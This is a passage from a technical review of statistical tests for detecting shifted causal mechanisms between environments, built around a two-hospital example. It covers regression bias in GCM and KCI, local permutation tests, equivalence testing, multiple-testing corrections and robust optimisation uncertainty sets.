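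Assumptions about the data can also make a test both valid and powerful. For example, an analyst who already knows how M depends on X can compare averages of M − X, as in the first section, because her knowledge rules out the imaginary hospitals with hidden digits. Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a suitable test requires knowledge of the subject, and they designed GCM so that the analyst only needs to know which regressions will predict well.

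The theorems also allow a test whose false positive rate approaches 5 per cent for any given distribution as the sample grows. The sample size needed depends on the distribution, and no single size is enough for all of them.

Some real shifts do not closely resemble any case without a shift. Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions are at least 1/24 away from every conditionally independent one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Any given test wrongly detects a shift under some unshifted distribution, but no single distribution causes this error in every test.

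### Errors in the regressions

False positives are common even with ordinary data, where nobody expects a patient's severity to contain her laboratory reading in its thirtieth decimal place. He et al. trace these false positives to errors in the regressions. They show that an analyst who knew the true conditional means could run a version of KCI that is valid at every sample size and eventually detects any shift. This version is only a proof of principle, because with Gaussian kernels and 1,000 patients its threshold is 1.75, while the quantity that the statistic estimates cannot exceed 1. But it shows that the difficulty in the impossibility theorem comes entirely from having to estimate the conditional means.

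In GCM, for example, the average product of residuals is biased only if both regressions are wrong for the same patients. This happens easily when testing Y given M, because both the average dose and the probability of coming from hospital 1 rise with the reading, and regression methods often smooth such trends too much. Both predictions are then too low for patients with high readings and too high for patients with low ones, so the two errors have the same sign for every patient. If each prediction is off by 0.1, the products average 0.01 when they should average zero.

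| Patients in both hospitals together | Expected value of T | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 54% |

(The table assumes that the errors stay the same size, for example because the analyst fitted the regressions once on older records.)

The same thing happens with KCI, which estimates squares of such averages. The square of the average product has a bias of 0.0001, and the threshold for rejecting is about 0.9/n, so the bias overtakes the threshold at about 9,000 patients. He and colleagues show that this pattern is general. KCI's threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the bias from a fixed pair of regressions does not shrink, so a false positive becomes almost certain with enough test data. Preventing this requires regressions that improve fast enough, as the test sample grows, for the bias to shrink faster than 1/n.

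Pogodin and colleagues derived a formula for KCI's bias when nothing has shifted. If a(m) is the error in the predicted features of the dose at reading m, and b(m) is the error in the predicted label, then

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}\big[k(M,M')\,\langle a(M),a(M')\rangle\,b(M)\,b(M')\big]$$

where M and M′ are the readings of two different patients. The kernel k gives most weight to pairs with similar readings. Regression errors usually change smoothly, so similar patients have similar errors, and both products tend to be positive. KCI's focus on similar patients helps it detect shifts that GCM misses, but also makes it sensitive to errors of this kind.

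He and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with three conditioning variables, using 200 data points to train the regressions and 200 for the test. In one design, the means of both tested variables depended on the same conditioning variable, and KCI's false positive rate was 0.21 when it should have been 0.05. In the other, each mean depended on a different conditioning variable, which made the regression errors less related, and the rate was 0.10. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the second has a standard error of about 0.03. Testing Y given M resembles the first design, because the dose and the hospital label both depend on M.

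More training data solved the problem in a simpler design with one conditioning variable. The false positive rate rose sharply for some kernel widths with 200 training points, but stayed near 0.05 for every width with 1,000. The test sample had 200 points in both cases.

A kernel width that suits the regressions may be poor for detecting shifts, so He and colleagues recommend choosing the width that maximises the test's estimated power on the training data. But if the regressions are poor, this can select the width that best detects their errors. Using separate data for the test does not help, because the errors are in the regressions.

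He and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a test on photographs of faces. The test checks whether a region of the face, such as the eyes, adds information about a person's age beyond what the rest of the photograph shows. An earlier study used a neural network pretrained on other images and found p-values above 0.05 for the regions it tested. When He and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, its age predictions were less accurate and the p-values fell for every region. The photographs had not changed, so the lower p-values reflected worse predictions rather than stronger evidence.

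The gap that He and colleagues found in the original proof of KCI's validity also concerns estimated regressions. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a property that holds for the true conditional means but may not hold for means estimated with a fixed amount of smoothing.

### Parents that barely overlap

Imperfect conditioning causes the largest errors when a variable's parents have very different distributions in the two environments. Suppose hospital 1's instrument reads five units too high instead of one, and the doctors still respond to readings in the same way. The difference in mean dose rises from 0.45 to 3.87 among patients with positive readings, and it becomes five times as large within narrow groups of readings.

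The larger fault also leaves fewer patients to compare, because most readings are near 0 in hospital 0 and near 5 in hospital 1, and only patients with readings around 2.5 are common enough in both. With 500 patients per hospital, the comparison is about as informative as one with 58 patients per hospital and identical distributions of readings. For the original fault of one unit, the equivalent number is 444. The analyst can calculate the ratio of the equivalent number to the actual number by averaging $4\hat g(1-\hat g)$ over patients, where $\hat g$ is GCM's estimated probability that a patient comes from hospital 1. This average is 1 if the readings have the same distribution in both hospitals and 0 if they do not overlap. It should be about 0.89 for the original fault and 0.12 for the larger one.

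With so few comparable patients, the result depends on what the regression assumes about the other patients. Suppose doctors in both hospitals raise the dose more slowly once the reading passes 2.5. A regression that fits a straight line will miss this bend, and the doctors in hospital 1 will appear to set doses differently. A bend at 2.5 and a real difference between the hospitals would produce almost the same data.

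An unshifted variable can be flagged even when its parents can take the same values in both environments, which is the usual theoretical condition. Normal distributions satisfy this condition however far apart they are. The analyst can restrict the test to patients with close counterparts in the other hospital, which avoids most false positives but may leave too few patients to detect a real shift.

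### Fitting one regression twice

Pogodin and colleagues reduce KCI's bias with a modified test, SplitKCI. KCI's statistic compares pairs of patients, using the same fitted regression to compute both patients' residuals. A chance error in that fit therefore enters twice, and its square does not average out to zero. SplitKCI fits one of the two regressions twice, on separate halves of the training data, and takes one patient's residual from each fit. The chance errors in the two fits are independent, so they cancel on average. Errors that both fits share, such as those from too much smoothing, remain. Each fit is slightly worse because it uses only half the data, but the reduction in bias usually outweighs this.

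Two other changes help further:

- **Extra data for one regression.** Patients with a recorded reading but no recorded dose cannot take part in the test itself. They can still improve the estimated probability that a patient comes from hospital 1, given her reading.
- **A simpler model for the other regression.** Only one regression has to be accurate in the long run, so the other can use a restricted model that learns faster from little data. For a variable with a few possible values, such as the hospital label, this could be based on logistic regression.

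In simulations, SplitKCI's false positive rate came closer to 0.05 than KCI's, but did not always reach it. In one problem with 100 test points, it reached 0.05 when both regressions had plenty of training data, but not when only one did. In another problem with 40 conditioning variables, neither kernel test reached 0.05, although both came much closer than GCM. SplitKCI also missed slightly more real dependences than KCI. Part of this advantage for KCI is spurious, because the bias that causes its false positives also makes it reject more often when a dependence is real.

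KCI and SplitKCI both worked well on real data with a single conditioning variable. The data came from a study of whether car insurance in four US states cost more in minority neighbourhoods for drivers with the same risk. To remove any such effect, Pogodin and colleagues divided the drivers into 20 groups by risk and shuffled the prices within each group. Both tests then rejected conditional independence about 5 per cent of the time, as they should. On the original prices, both rejected it in all four states.

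SplitKCI is provably valid in large samples even when the regressions are estimated, and so is KCI when its threshold comes from the wild bootstrap. The proof for both requires the training data to grow much faster than the test data. Even when the relationships are very smooth, testing on ten times as many patients requires more than a hundred times as many for training. An analyst with a fixed number of patients should therefore use most of them to fit the regressions.

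### Shuffling labels among similar patients

Another approach is to shuffle hospital labels among patients whose parents have nearly, but not exactly, the same values. Kim and colleagues analysed this local permutation test in 2022, using groups fixed before seeing the data. The false positive rate depends heavily on the width of the groups. With groups one unit wide, a test of Y given M has a false positive rate of about 9 per cent with 500 patients per hospital and nearly 50 per cent with 5,000.

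Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the analyst form the groups after seeing the parents' values, though not the other variables. For example, she can sort the patients by reading and pair each one with a neighbour. If group k contains $m_k$ patients, the false positive rate is at most

$$\alpha+4\sum_k (m_k-1)\,D^Y_k\,D^E_k$$

where $D^Y_k$ is the largest total variation distance between the dose distributions of any two patients in the group, and $D^E_k$ is the largest difference between their probabilities of coming from hospital 1. As in GCM, the two terms multiply, so the test stays nearly valid if either is close to zero. If two paired patients' readings differ by 0.1, $D^Y_k$ is 0.04 and $D^E_k$ is at most 0.0125, so the pair adds at most 0.002 to the limit. With 1,000 patients, most neighbours differ by less than 0.01 and add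 less than 0.00002.

Using small groups sacrifices surprisingly little power. For a simple model with normal noise, Chen and colleagues show that pairs need about twice as many patients as the best possible test, which uses the true distributions, while groups of six need only about 20 per cent more. Large groups are riskier. In simulations with between 200 and 6,400 data points, the largest groups had a false positive rate close to 1 in small samples, although in theory such groups become valid as the sample grows. Some large groups appeared to have more power than the best possible test, but only because their tests rejected too often, even when there was nothing to find.

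The test becomes less reliable as the number of parents grows, because similar patients are harder to find. With d continuous parents, the distance between neighbours shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/d}$. The limit above guarantees validity in large samples only if this distance shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which requires a single parent. Chen and colleagues also prove a sharper limit for statistics that add up a separate score from each group, and by the same reasoning it covers up to three parents. A guarantee for a variable with ten parents would need further structure, such as most of the parents having little effect.

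These limits also assume that patients with similar values of the parent variables have similar distributions of the tested variables. Chen and colleagues prove that the average mismatch between neighbours always shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but can do so arbitrarily slowly. The mismatch would shrink extremely slowly for a relationship that depends on the thirtieth decimal place, so the result is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

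### Using a known distribution

The problem disappears if the analyst knows one of the two conditional distributions. Suppose a lottery assigned patients to hospitals, with sicker patients more likely to go to hospital 1, and the organisers recorded the odds. To test whether M given X has shifted, the analyst draws new hospital labels for the patients using those odds, recalculates her test statistic, and repeats this many times. If M has not shifted, the real labels are one more draw from the same lottery. Counting them as one of the draws, the share of draws with a statistic at least as large as the real one is therefore a valid p-value for any statistic and any sample size.

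Few comparisons between environments have recorded odds. Even in this example, the lottery would not give the probabilities needed to test Y given M, because they also depend on how each hospital's instrument works. The analyst would have to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can again cause false positives. He and colleagues cite a result that the false positive rate rises by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of the labels. If the true probability is 0.5 for every patient and the analyst assumes 0.51, this distance is 0.08 for 100 patients but 0.68 for 10,000. The bound is therefore of little use in large samples unless the estimates improve as the sample grows.

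## Missed shifts, and testing many variables at once

Suppose the laboratory instrument in hospital 1 reads only 0.2 units too high instead of one. The noise in the reading M has a standard deviation of 1, so the shift is 0.2 noise standard deviations. To look for it, the analyst regresses M on illness severity X and the hospital label, and tests whether the label's coefficient is zero. The number of patients she needs from each hospital is about

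$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\text{threshold}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,\Big(1+\frac{d^2}{4}\Big)$$

where δ is the shift, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and d is the difference between the hospitals' mean severities, in units of the standard deviation within a hospital. For a threshold of 0.05 and 80 per cent power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If severity is the same in both hospitals, she needs 392 patients from each.

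| Shift, in noise standard deviations | Patients per hospital, same severity | Patients per hospital, mean severity two standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 785 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |

The numbers double in the last column because severity and the hospital label become strongly correlated. When the hospitals' mean severities are two standard deviations apart, severity explains half the variance of the label, and only the other half helps to distinguish a faulty instrument from sicker patients. The doubling assumes that M depends linearly on X. With flexible regressions, as in the generalised covariance measure (GCM), detecting a shift of 0.2 requires about 870 patients per hospital, because patients whose severity is rare in one hospital contribute little to the test.

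Holding a parent fixed can also increase power. If severity has the same distribution in both hospitals and the analyst ignores it, the readings have a variance of 2 instead of 1, and she needs 785 patients per hospital instead of 392. Power therefore rises when she conditions on variables that predict the reading but not the hospital. Conditioning on variables that predict the hospital but not the reading lowers power, which is a reason not to hold fixed everything that came before M, even though that test is valid.

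*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* also warns that power falls as the conditioning set grows. For a test of partial correlation, part of the loss occurs because each conditioning variable reduces the effective sample size by one patient. A test with 30 patients and ten conditioning variables is as precise as a test with 20 patients and no conditioning variables. With 800 patients, this loss is negligible.

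The cost is much greater if the analyst wants to detect any shift at all, including one that raises readings for some kinds of patient and lowers them for others. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many data points this takes when the conditioning variables divide the data into N cells and the two tested variables are binary. If ε is the total variation distance from the nearest distribution without a shift, the number grows in proportion to

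$$\max\Big(\frac{N^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^2},\ \min\Big(\frac{N^{7/8}}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{N^{6/7}}{\varepsilon^{8/7}}\Big)\Big)$$

No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time. Ten yes-or-no parents make 1,024 cells, and at ε = 0.1, an eleventh parent raises the required sample size by 83 per cent. Shifts are hard to detect because many cells contain too few patients to be informative. The test of Canonne and colleagues uses only cells with at least four patients. A shift in the same direction in every cell is much easier to find, because the analyst can add up the differences across cells.

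### What a non-rejection shows

With 100 patients per hospital, the test has a 29 per cent chance of detecting the shift of 0.2, so most studies of that size would miss the instrument's fault. Suppose the analyst observes a difference of 0.1, with a p-value of 0.48. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift runs from −0.18 to 0.38, so the data are compatible with no shift and also with one nearly twice as large as the real one.

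An equivalence test can provide evidence that a mechanism is stable, or nearly so. The analyst chooses a margin, the largest shift that would not matter in practice. If doctors ignore differences below 0.2, she might choose 0.2. The null hypothesis is that the shift is at least 0.2 in either direction. She tests each direction separately and concludes that the shift is within the margin if she rejects both hypotheses. At a threshold of 0.05, this happens exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

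| Patients per hospital | Observed shift | p-value for no shift | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.48 | −0.13 to 0.33 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Any shift is within the margin |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | below 0.001 | 0.23 to 0.37 | M has shifted by more than the margin |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.03 to 0.07 | M has shifted, but within the margin |

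*Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) describes a common procedure that runs the equivalence test only if the ordinary test finds nothing. Running both is better because, as the last row shows, an ordinary test will flag shifts that are too small to matter in large samples. Running both does not require a stricter threshold, because "no shift" and "a shift beyond the margin" cannot both be true, so the analyst can wrongly reject at most one of them. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) gives this argument for what Goeman and colleagues called the three-sided test.

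Showing stability takes a lot of data. If the instruments are identical, a test needs about 430 patients per hospital to have 80 per cent power to show stability within a margin of 0.2. If one instrument reads 0.1 too high, which is still within the margin, the test needs about 1,240 patients per hospital.

Few published null results would pass such a test. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examined 15 null effects from a replication project. Eleven of them met the usual criterion for replication, a p-value above 0.05 in both the original study and the repeat. But direct measures of the evidence that an effect was absent were inconclusive for 11 of the 15.

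The margin has to be fixed in advance, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to include almost any result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, set its margin at 0.4 standard deviations before the experiment and required the whole 95 per cent interval to fit inside it, which is stricter than the 90 per cent rule. Another comparison in the study had an interval too wide for its margin, and the paper does not conclude that the effect exists or that it is absent.

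An equivalence test only covers the quantity it measures. If hospital 1's instrument doubles the contribution of severity, the average difference between the hospitals is zero, and a large study would show that this difference is within any reasonable margin, even though the readings would be badly wrong for very sick patients. The analyst could add intervals for the difference in slopes and for the noise variance. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) tests for all these changes together, but its statistic is not in units of readings or doses, so it is hard to decide what value would be negligible.

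### Shifts that a test cannot see

If a shift leaves the quantity that a test measures at zero, more data will not help the test detect it. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) compared six ways of testing whether a conditional distribution differs between environments, and described blind spots in several of them.

One approach predicts M from X, with and without the hospital label, and checks whether the label improves the predictions. It misses the shift when an instrument only adds noise, because the best prediction is the same in both hospitals. Another approach fits a single regression to the pooled patients and compares the distributions of the residuals between hospitals. This detects the extra noise but misses the doubled contribution of severity, X. M equals X plus noise in hospital 0 and 2X plus noise in hospital 1, so the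 pooled regression has a slope of 1.5. The residuals are −X/2 plus noise and X/2 plus noise, which have the same distribution because X is symmetric around zero. Checking whether the residuals are correlated with X within each hospital would reveal the shift.

(The published example of this second blind spot has slopes of 2 and −1, and gives the second environment only 0.3 times as much noise. With standard normal variables and equal sample sizes, the residuals' variances would then be 3.25 and 2.34, so a large sample would reveal the shift after all. The example works if the noise is the same in both.)

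He and colleagues constructed a dependence that GCM cannot detect and KCI detects only with the right settings. Two variables each depend on a third, C, which is standard normal, and their noise terms have a correlation of sin(βC). The correlation is positive for some values of C and negative for others, and averages zero. GCM therefore has no power, and KCI's power depends on its kernel width ℓ. If the width is too large, the positive and negative regions cancel as they do in GCM, which corresponds to an infinite width. Very few pairs of data points are similar enough to contribute to the test if the width is too small.

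In the hospital example, an equivalent fault is an instrument in hospital 1 that adds sin(βX) to each reading, so it reads up to one unit too high at some severities and up to one unit too low at others. A larger β makes the error alternate more quickly as severity increases. The table shows the expected KCI statistic for 100 patients per hospital, divided by the standard deviation it has when nothing has shifted. The calculation assumes perfect regressions and uses the readings and labels themselves as features. The test rejects when the observed ratio is above roughly 2.

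| Kernel width ℓ | Slowly alternating error (β = 1) | Quickly alternating error (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| infinite (as in GCM) | 0 | 0 |

A width of 1 is a natural choice for a variable with a standard deviation of 1. It works well for the slow error but would usually miss the quick one.

### Choosing the kernel width

Software often reuses the kernel width that worked best in the regressions for the test itself. He et al. give an engineering example of how this can fail. Slow trends in a machine's vibration may predict the behaviour of each of two parts, while the parts affect each other only through rapid resonances. A wide kernel then suits the regressions, but the test needs a narrow one to detect the resonances.

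This is why they recommend choosing the width for power, as the previous section mentioned. In large samples, the probability that KCI rejects when there is a real dependence is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\;\mathrm{KCI}}{\sigma}-\frac{\sqrt n\;t_n}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, KCI is the quantity that the statistic estimates, σ/√n is the statistic's standard deviation, and $t_n$ is the threshold. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the first term dominates in large samples, and the best width is the one with the highest ratio of KCI to σ. The analyst estimates this ratio for several widths on one part of the data, picks the highest, and runs the test on the rest. In simulations with 200 test points, the widths that this ratio favoured were also the ones that detected the dependence most often.

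However, as also described there, this can favour the kernel width that best detects the regressions' errors, which increases false positives. In a test without conditioning variables, the analyst can choose any kernel and then shuffle one variable to get a correct threshold. KCI has no such safeguard, because its threshold relies on the regressions being accurate. Weighted GCM has the same problem, because it learns its weights from the residuals of the same imperfect regressions.

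An inflated false positive rate also makes measured power misleading. In the two simulations with three conditioning variables, KCI missed no dependences in the design where its false positive rate was 21 per cent, and missed 8 per cent in the design where the rate was 10 per cent. Its apparently higher power in the first design may come partly from rejecting independence too often.

### Many variables, many chances of a false alarm

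The earlier example has fifty tests, covering ten variables in five new datasets. If no variable has shifted and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent, and the average number of false positives is 2.5. The tests are not quite independent, because all five comparisons for a variable use the same training data. If those five always agreed, there would effectively be ten tests and the probability would be 40 per cent, so the actual probability is somewhere between 40 and 92 per cent.

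The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. This limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive in the whole list, however the tests depend on one another. The correction lowers power unless the sample is made larger. The table again uses a shift of 0.2 and equal severity.

| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Power with 392 patients per hospital | Patients per hospital for 80% power |
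|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 392 |
| 15 | 0.0033 | 45% | 713 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 31% | 854 |

Going from one test to 15 requires 82 per cent more patients, but going from 15 to 50 requires only another 20 per cent. An analyst whose sample is already large enough to allow for the correction can therefore add more variables with relatively few extra patients.

As noted earlier, a comment in the pseudocode of Avery and colleagues divides the p-value instead, which loosens the test. With ten variables, this flags every p-value below 0.5, so half of all unshifted variables end up on the list. With more than twenty, it flags every variable. The comment also counts only the variables, although the algorithm loops over the datasets too, so ten variables and five datasets need a threshold of 0.001. (The correction appears only as a suggestion in a comment, so it does not show that the experiments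 used it.)

Perry and colleagues divide the threshold correctly, using 0.05/d for a graph with d variables. This limits the family-wise error rate to 5 per cent for each pair of environments. Their simulations with three environments compare three pairs, so the limit for a whole graph is 15 per cent.

A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the flagged variables, counted as zero if there are none. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and flags the variables with the k smallest p-values. Suppose 15 tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the other ten are above 0.1. Without a correction, the analyst flags five variables. Bonferroni flags only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg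 flags four, because 0.012 is below 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, but 0.03 is above 5 × 0.05/15 = 0.0167.

If nothing has shifted, any flag is false and the two error rates are the same. They differ when several variables have shifted, because controlling the false discovery rate allows an occasional false flag in a long list. That suits a first screening of many variables, where someone will check each flagged variable. Bonferroni is preferable when a single false alarm has serious consequences, such as taking a laboratory out of service. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, and comparisons that share training data do not necessarily meet this condition.

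Stricter thresholds have another drawback if the analyst uses the same tests to learn the causal graph. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* explains that a false positive leaves an extra edge in the graph, while a miss removes a real edge and can cause further errors by also removing information that the algorithm needs to direct other edges. An analyst who tightens the threshold to avoid false arrows from the environment label may therefore end up with a worse graph.

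### Pooling environments or comparing them in pairs

With six hospitals and three variables, the analyst can organise the tests in three ways:

- Pool all six and test once per variable whether its mechanism is the same everywhere, for 3 tests.
- Compare each of the other five with the training hospital, for 15 tests.
- Compare every pair of hospitals, for 45 tests.

Suppose the instrument in one of the five new hospitals reads 0.2 too high and nothing else has shifted. With a Bonferroni correction in both cases, the pooled test has 80 per cent power with about 490 patients per hospital, while the comparison with the training hospital needs 713. The pooled test needs fewer patients because it uses all the unaffected hospitals as a reference and has a weaker correction. But if the pooled test rejects, it shows only that M differs somewhere, so she would need further tests to find the faulty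 instrument.

Comparing every hospital with the training data is enough in principle to find all the shifted variables, but in finite samples it can miss some. Suppose one hospital's instrument reads 0.1 higher than the training hospital's and another's reads 0.1 lower. With 392 patients at each hospital and no correction, each comparison with the training data has 29 per cent power. Comparing the two hospitals directly has 80 per cent power, because their readings differ by 0.2.

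Each pairwise test uses fewer data points than a pooled test, so its result is less reliable. In simulations by Perry and colleagues, the pooled method drew few arrows, most of them correct, while the pairwise Mechanism Shift Score made somewhat more mistakes when each environment had little data. With error-free tests, the advantage of pairwise testing was smaller when very few or nearly all mechanisms shifted.

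Pairwise testing can be faster than a single pooled test. The computing time of a standard kernel test grows with roughly the cube of the sample size. With six hospitals and 500 patients each, a pooled test handles 3,000 patients, so its computing time is roughly proportional to 3,000³, or 27 billion. The fifteen pairwise tests handle 1,000 patients each, for a total of 15 × 1,000³, or 15 billion.

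Extra environments help more clearly when the aim is to find the parents of one variable whose mechanism stays the same. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) compared four methods for this task in simulations where the other variables' mechanisms varied. As the number of environments grew, all four found more of the true parents, and they included no false parents in over 95 per cent of runs.

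### How the tests compare in simulations

Heinze-Deml and colleagues ran one of the first broad comparisons, with 15 versions of their six approaches. They simulated six variables in a fixed causal graph and varied the shapes of the relationships, the noise, the strength of the changes between environments and the sample size. They used the tests to look for each variable's parents by invariant causal prediction, which keeps the variables common to every conditioning set that passes.

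All the tests kept the probability of naming a false parent near or below 5 per cent, but this does not prove that the tests were valid. If a test wrongly rejects the true set of parents, the method often returns nothing, which does not count as an error. Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out that such mistakes can cancel out.

Power was much worse. They measured it by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of variables in both the true and the estimated set, divided by the number in either. It averaged about 0.4, where 1 is perfect, and even this overstates the power. Two of the six variables had no parents, so an empty set was a perfect answer for them, and a baseline that nearly always returned an empty set scored not much lower. The similarity was about a third for a variable with one parent and about a tenth for one with three.

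For the variable with one parent, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 reduced power. The larger sample made errors in the regressions statistically significant, so the tests rejected the true parent set more often. The most dependable approach fitted a smooth additive regression to the pooled data, then compared the residuals' averages and spreads between environments. It was always the best or close to it, although it can miss changes in slope.

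Lee and colleagues used simulations to compare twelve tests of the more direct question of whether an outcome's distribution given the covariates differs between two groups. They ran each setting 500 times, so a false positive rate near 5 per cent has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The table covers their linear simulation with restricted covariates and a shift of 0.5. It adds false positive rates, a smaller sample and two more tests to the power figures given earlier.

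| Test | False positives, 200 data points | False positives, 2,000 | Shifts detected, 200 | Shifts detected, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCM | 5% | 6% | 36% | 93% |
| RCIT, a fast approximation to KCI | 14% | 4% | 51% | 96% |
| Reweighting with a classifier | 22% | 6% | 39% | 99% |
| Reweighting with MMD on all test patients | 7% | 6% | 27% | 100% |
| Conditional MMD, without reweighting | 5% | 8% | 43% | 100% |
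| WGSC, which compares prediction models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 200 data points, RCIT and the classifier seem to detect more shifts than GCM, but they also raise three to four times as many false alarms, so GCM is the safer choice at that size. Lee and colleagues also found that RCIT gave too many false positives in small samples in all three of their simulations. With 2,000 data points, most of the tests work well and the choice matters less.

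The noise in this simulation follows a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. This is probably one reason why GCM needs many more data points to detect a shift of 0.5 than the 63 per group given by the formula for normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A power calculation that assumes normal noise can greatly underestimate the sample size needed when the data contain extreme values.

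The ranking changed in the other two simulations. In one, a covariate lost its effect on the outcome and the noise variance fell from 100 to between 10 and 20. WGSC did well and GCM did badly, the reverse of the linear case. In the second, the outcome was a cosine of the covariates and noise in one group and a different, randomly chosen function in the other group. RCIT and the reweighted MMD tests were among the strongest. An analyst who does not know what kind of shift to expect could run two tests with different strengths, such as GCM and a kernel test, and halve the threshold for each.

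Lee and colleagues also created shifts in two real datasets by choosing which records to sample. On diamond prices, with six covariates, most of the reweighting tests kept the false positive rate near 5 per cent. On the critical temperatures of superconductors, with 81 covariates, several of the tests, especially the classifier tests, gave too many false positives when a linear logistic regression estimated the weights. A more flexible kernel logistic regression largely solved the problem.

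*PAIR-CI* (2026) describes a newer test that had low error rates of both kinds on simulated data. The test shuffles values among similar data points and can handle incomplete records. Across three kinds of data, with 500 to 5,000 points and up to ten conditioning variables, its average false positive rate was about 5 per cent and its power was at least 97.5 per cent. The false positive rate reached 7.7 per cent in one setting with ten conditioning variables, where similar data points are harder to find. Such high power suggests that the simulated dependences were strong, so these results do not show how well the test would detect a shift as small as 0.2 noise standard deviations.

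## Limiting a robust optimisation to the shifted variables

A list of shifted variables can also narrow the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ of a distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which the first section introduced as a way to plan for future shifts. In symbols, the problem is

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\text{loss}(d)\big]$$

The inner maximisation finds the expected loss of a decision d under the worst distribution Q in $\mathcal U$, and the outer minimisation picks the decision for which this loss is lowest. If $\mathcal U$ is too small, it may leave out the environment where the decision will apply, but if it is too large, the analyst has to accept a higher loss to guard against distributions that will never occur.

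### Kullback–Leibler balls

The usual uncertainty set is a ball, which contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution P is at most a radius r:

$$\mathcal U=\{Q:\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\le r\}$$

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, use such a ball for problems like recommending products in a new market. They argue that the cultural and political differences between markets are too poorly understood to model one by one, so it helps to describe the whole shift with a single number, the radius r. They suggest two ways to choose r. If the analyst has data from several environments, she can measure how far apart those environments are. Otherwise, she can calculate the worst case for many radii and choose the largest radius whose worst case she can accept.

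A ball limits the size of a shift without modelling how it arises, as *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out. The two-hospital example shows what this costs. Suppose the dose Y is harmful, because side effects rise in proportion to it, and the training data come from hospital 0. As calculated earlier, the KL divergence of hospital 1 from hospital 0 is 0.5, so a ball needs a radius of at least 0.5 to contain hospital 1. To find the highest mean dose in the ball, the analyst does not have to search through distributions. Blanchet and colleagues use a standard result that reduces the problem to finding one number, α:

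$$\max_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[Y]=\min_{\alpha>0}\Big\{\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{Y/\alpha}\big]+\alpha r\Big\}$$

In hospital 0, Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 3, so the expression in braces is 3/(2α) + αr. Its smallest value is √(6r), which is about 1.73 when r is 0.5. The true mean dose in hospital 1 is 1.

In the distribution that gives 1.73, patients are 0.58 units sicker, the instrument reads 0.58 units too high, and doctors prescribe 0.58 units more than they should for each reading. Each change uses a third of the radius. Three small shifts add up to more than one large shift within the same radius because the divergence grows with the square of a shift, so halving a shift cuts its divergence to a quarter.

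If the analyst allows only M's mechanism to change, the same 0.5 is just enough for the instrument to read one unit too high, so the worst mean dose is 1, the true value. The gap widens with more variables. In a chain of ten variables like these, where one mechanism shifts by one unit, a ball that contains the shifted environment allows the last variable's mean to rise by up to 3.2.

This can change the decision. Suppose the hospitals could switch to a standard treatment with an average harm of 1.4 everywhere. An analyst who uses the ball would recommend it, because 1.4 is less than 1.73. An analyst who knows that only the instrument can vary would keep the current doses, because they cause less harm in both hospitals than the standard treatment would.

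### Ranges from structural equations

In *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models* (2025), an earlier version of their paper on robust bandit policies, Avery and colleagues object that distance-based uncertainty sets include implausible shifts, such as negative ages. (A KL ball excludes negative ages if they have zero probability in the training distribution, but balls based on some other distances do not.) They instead build the set from the mechanisms that CI tests have flagged as shifted.

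Their method is for contextual bandit problems, in which someone chooses an action for each person based on that person's recorded characteristics, and observes the reward of the chosen action but not of the others. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Since Y is now a reward, the worst case is the lowest mean of Y, and the aim is to find the policy for which this is highest. The method has five steps:

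1. Use CI tests to list the shifted variables, as described earlier.
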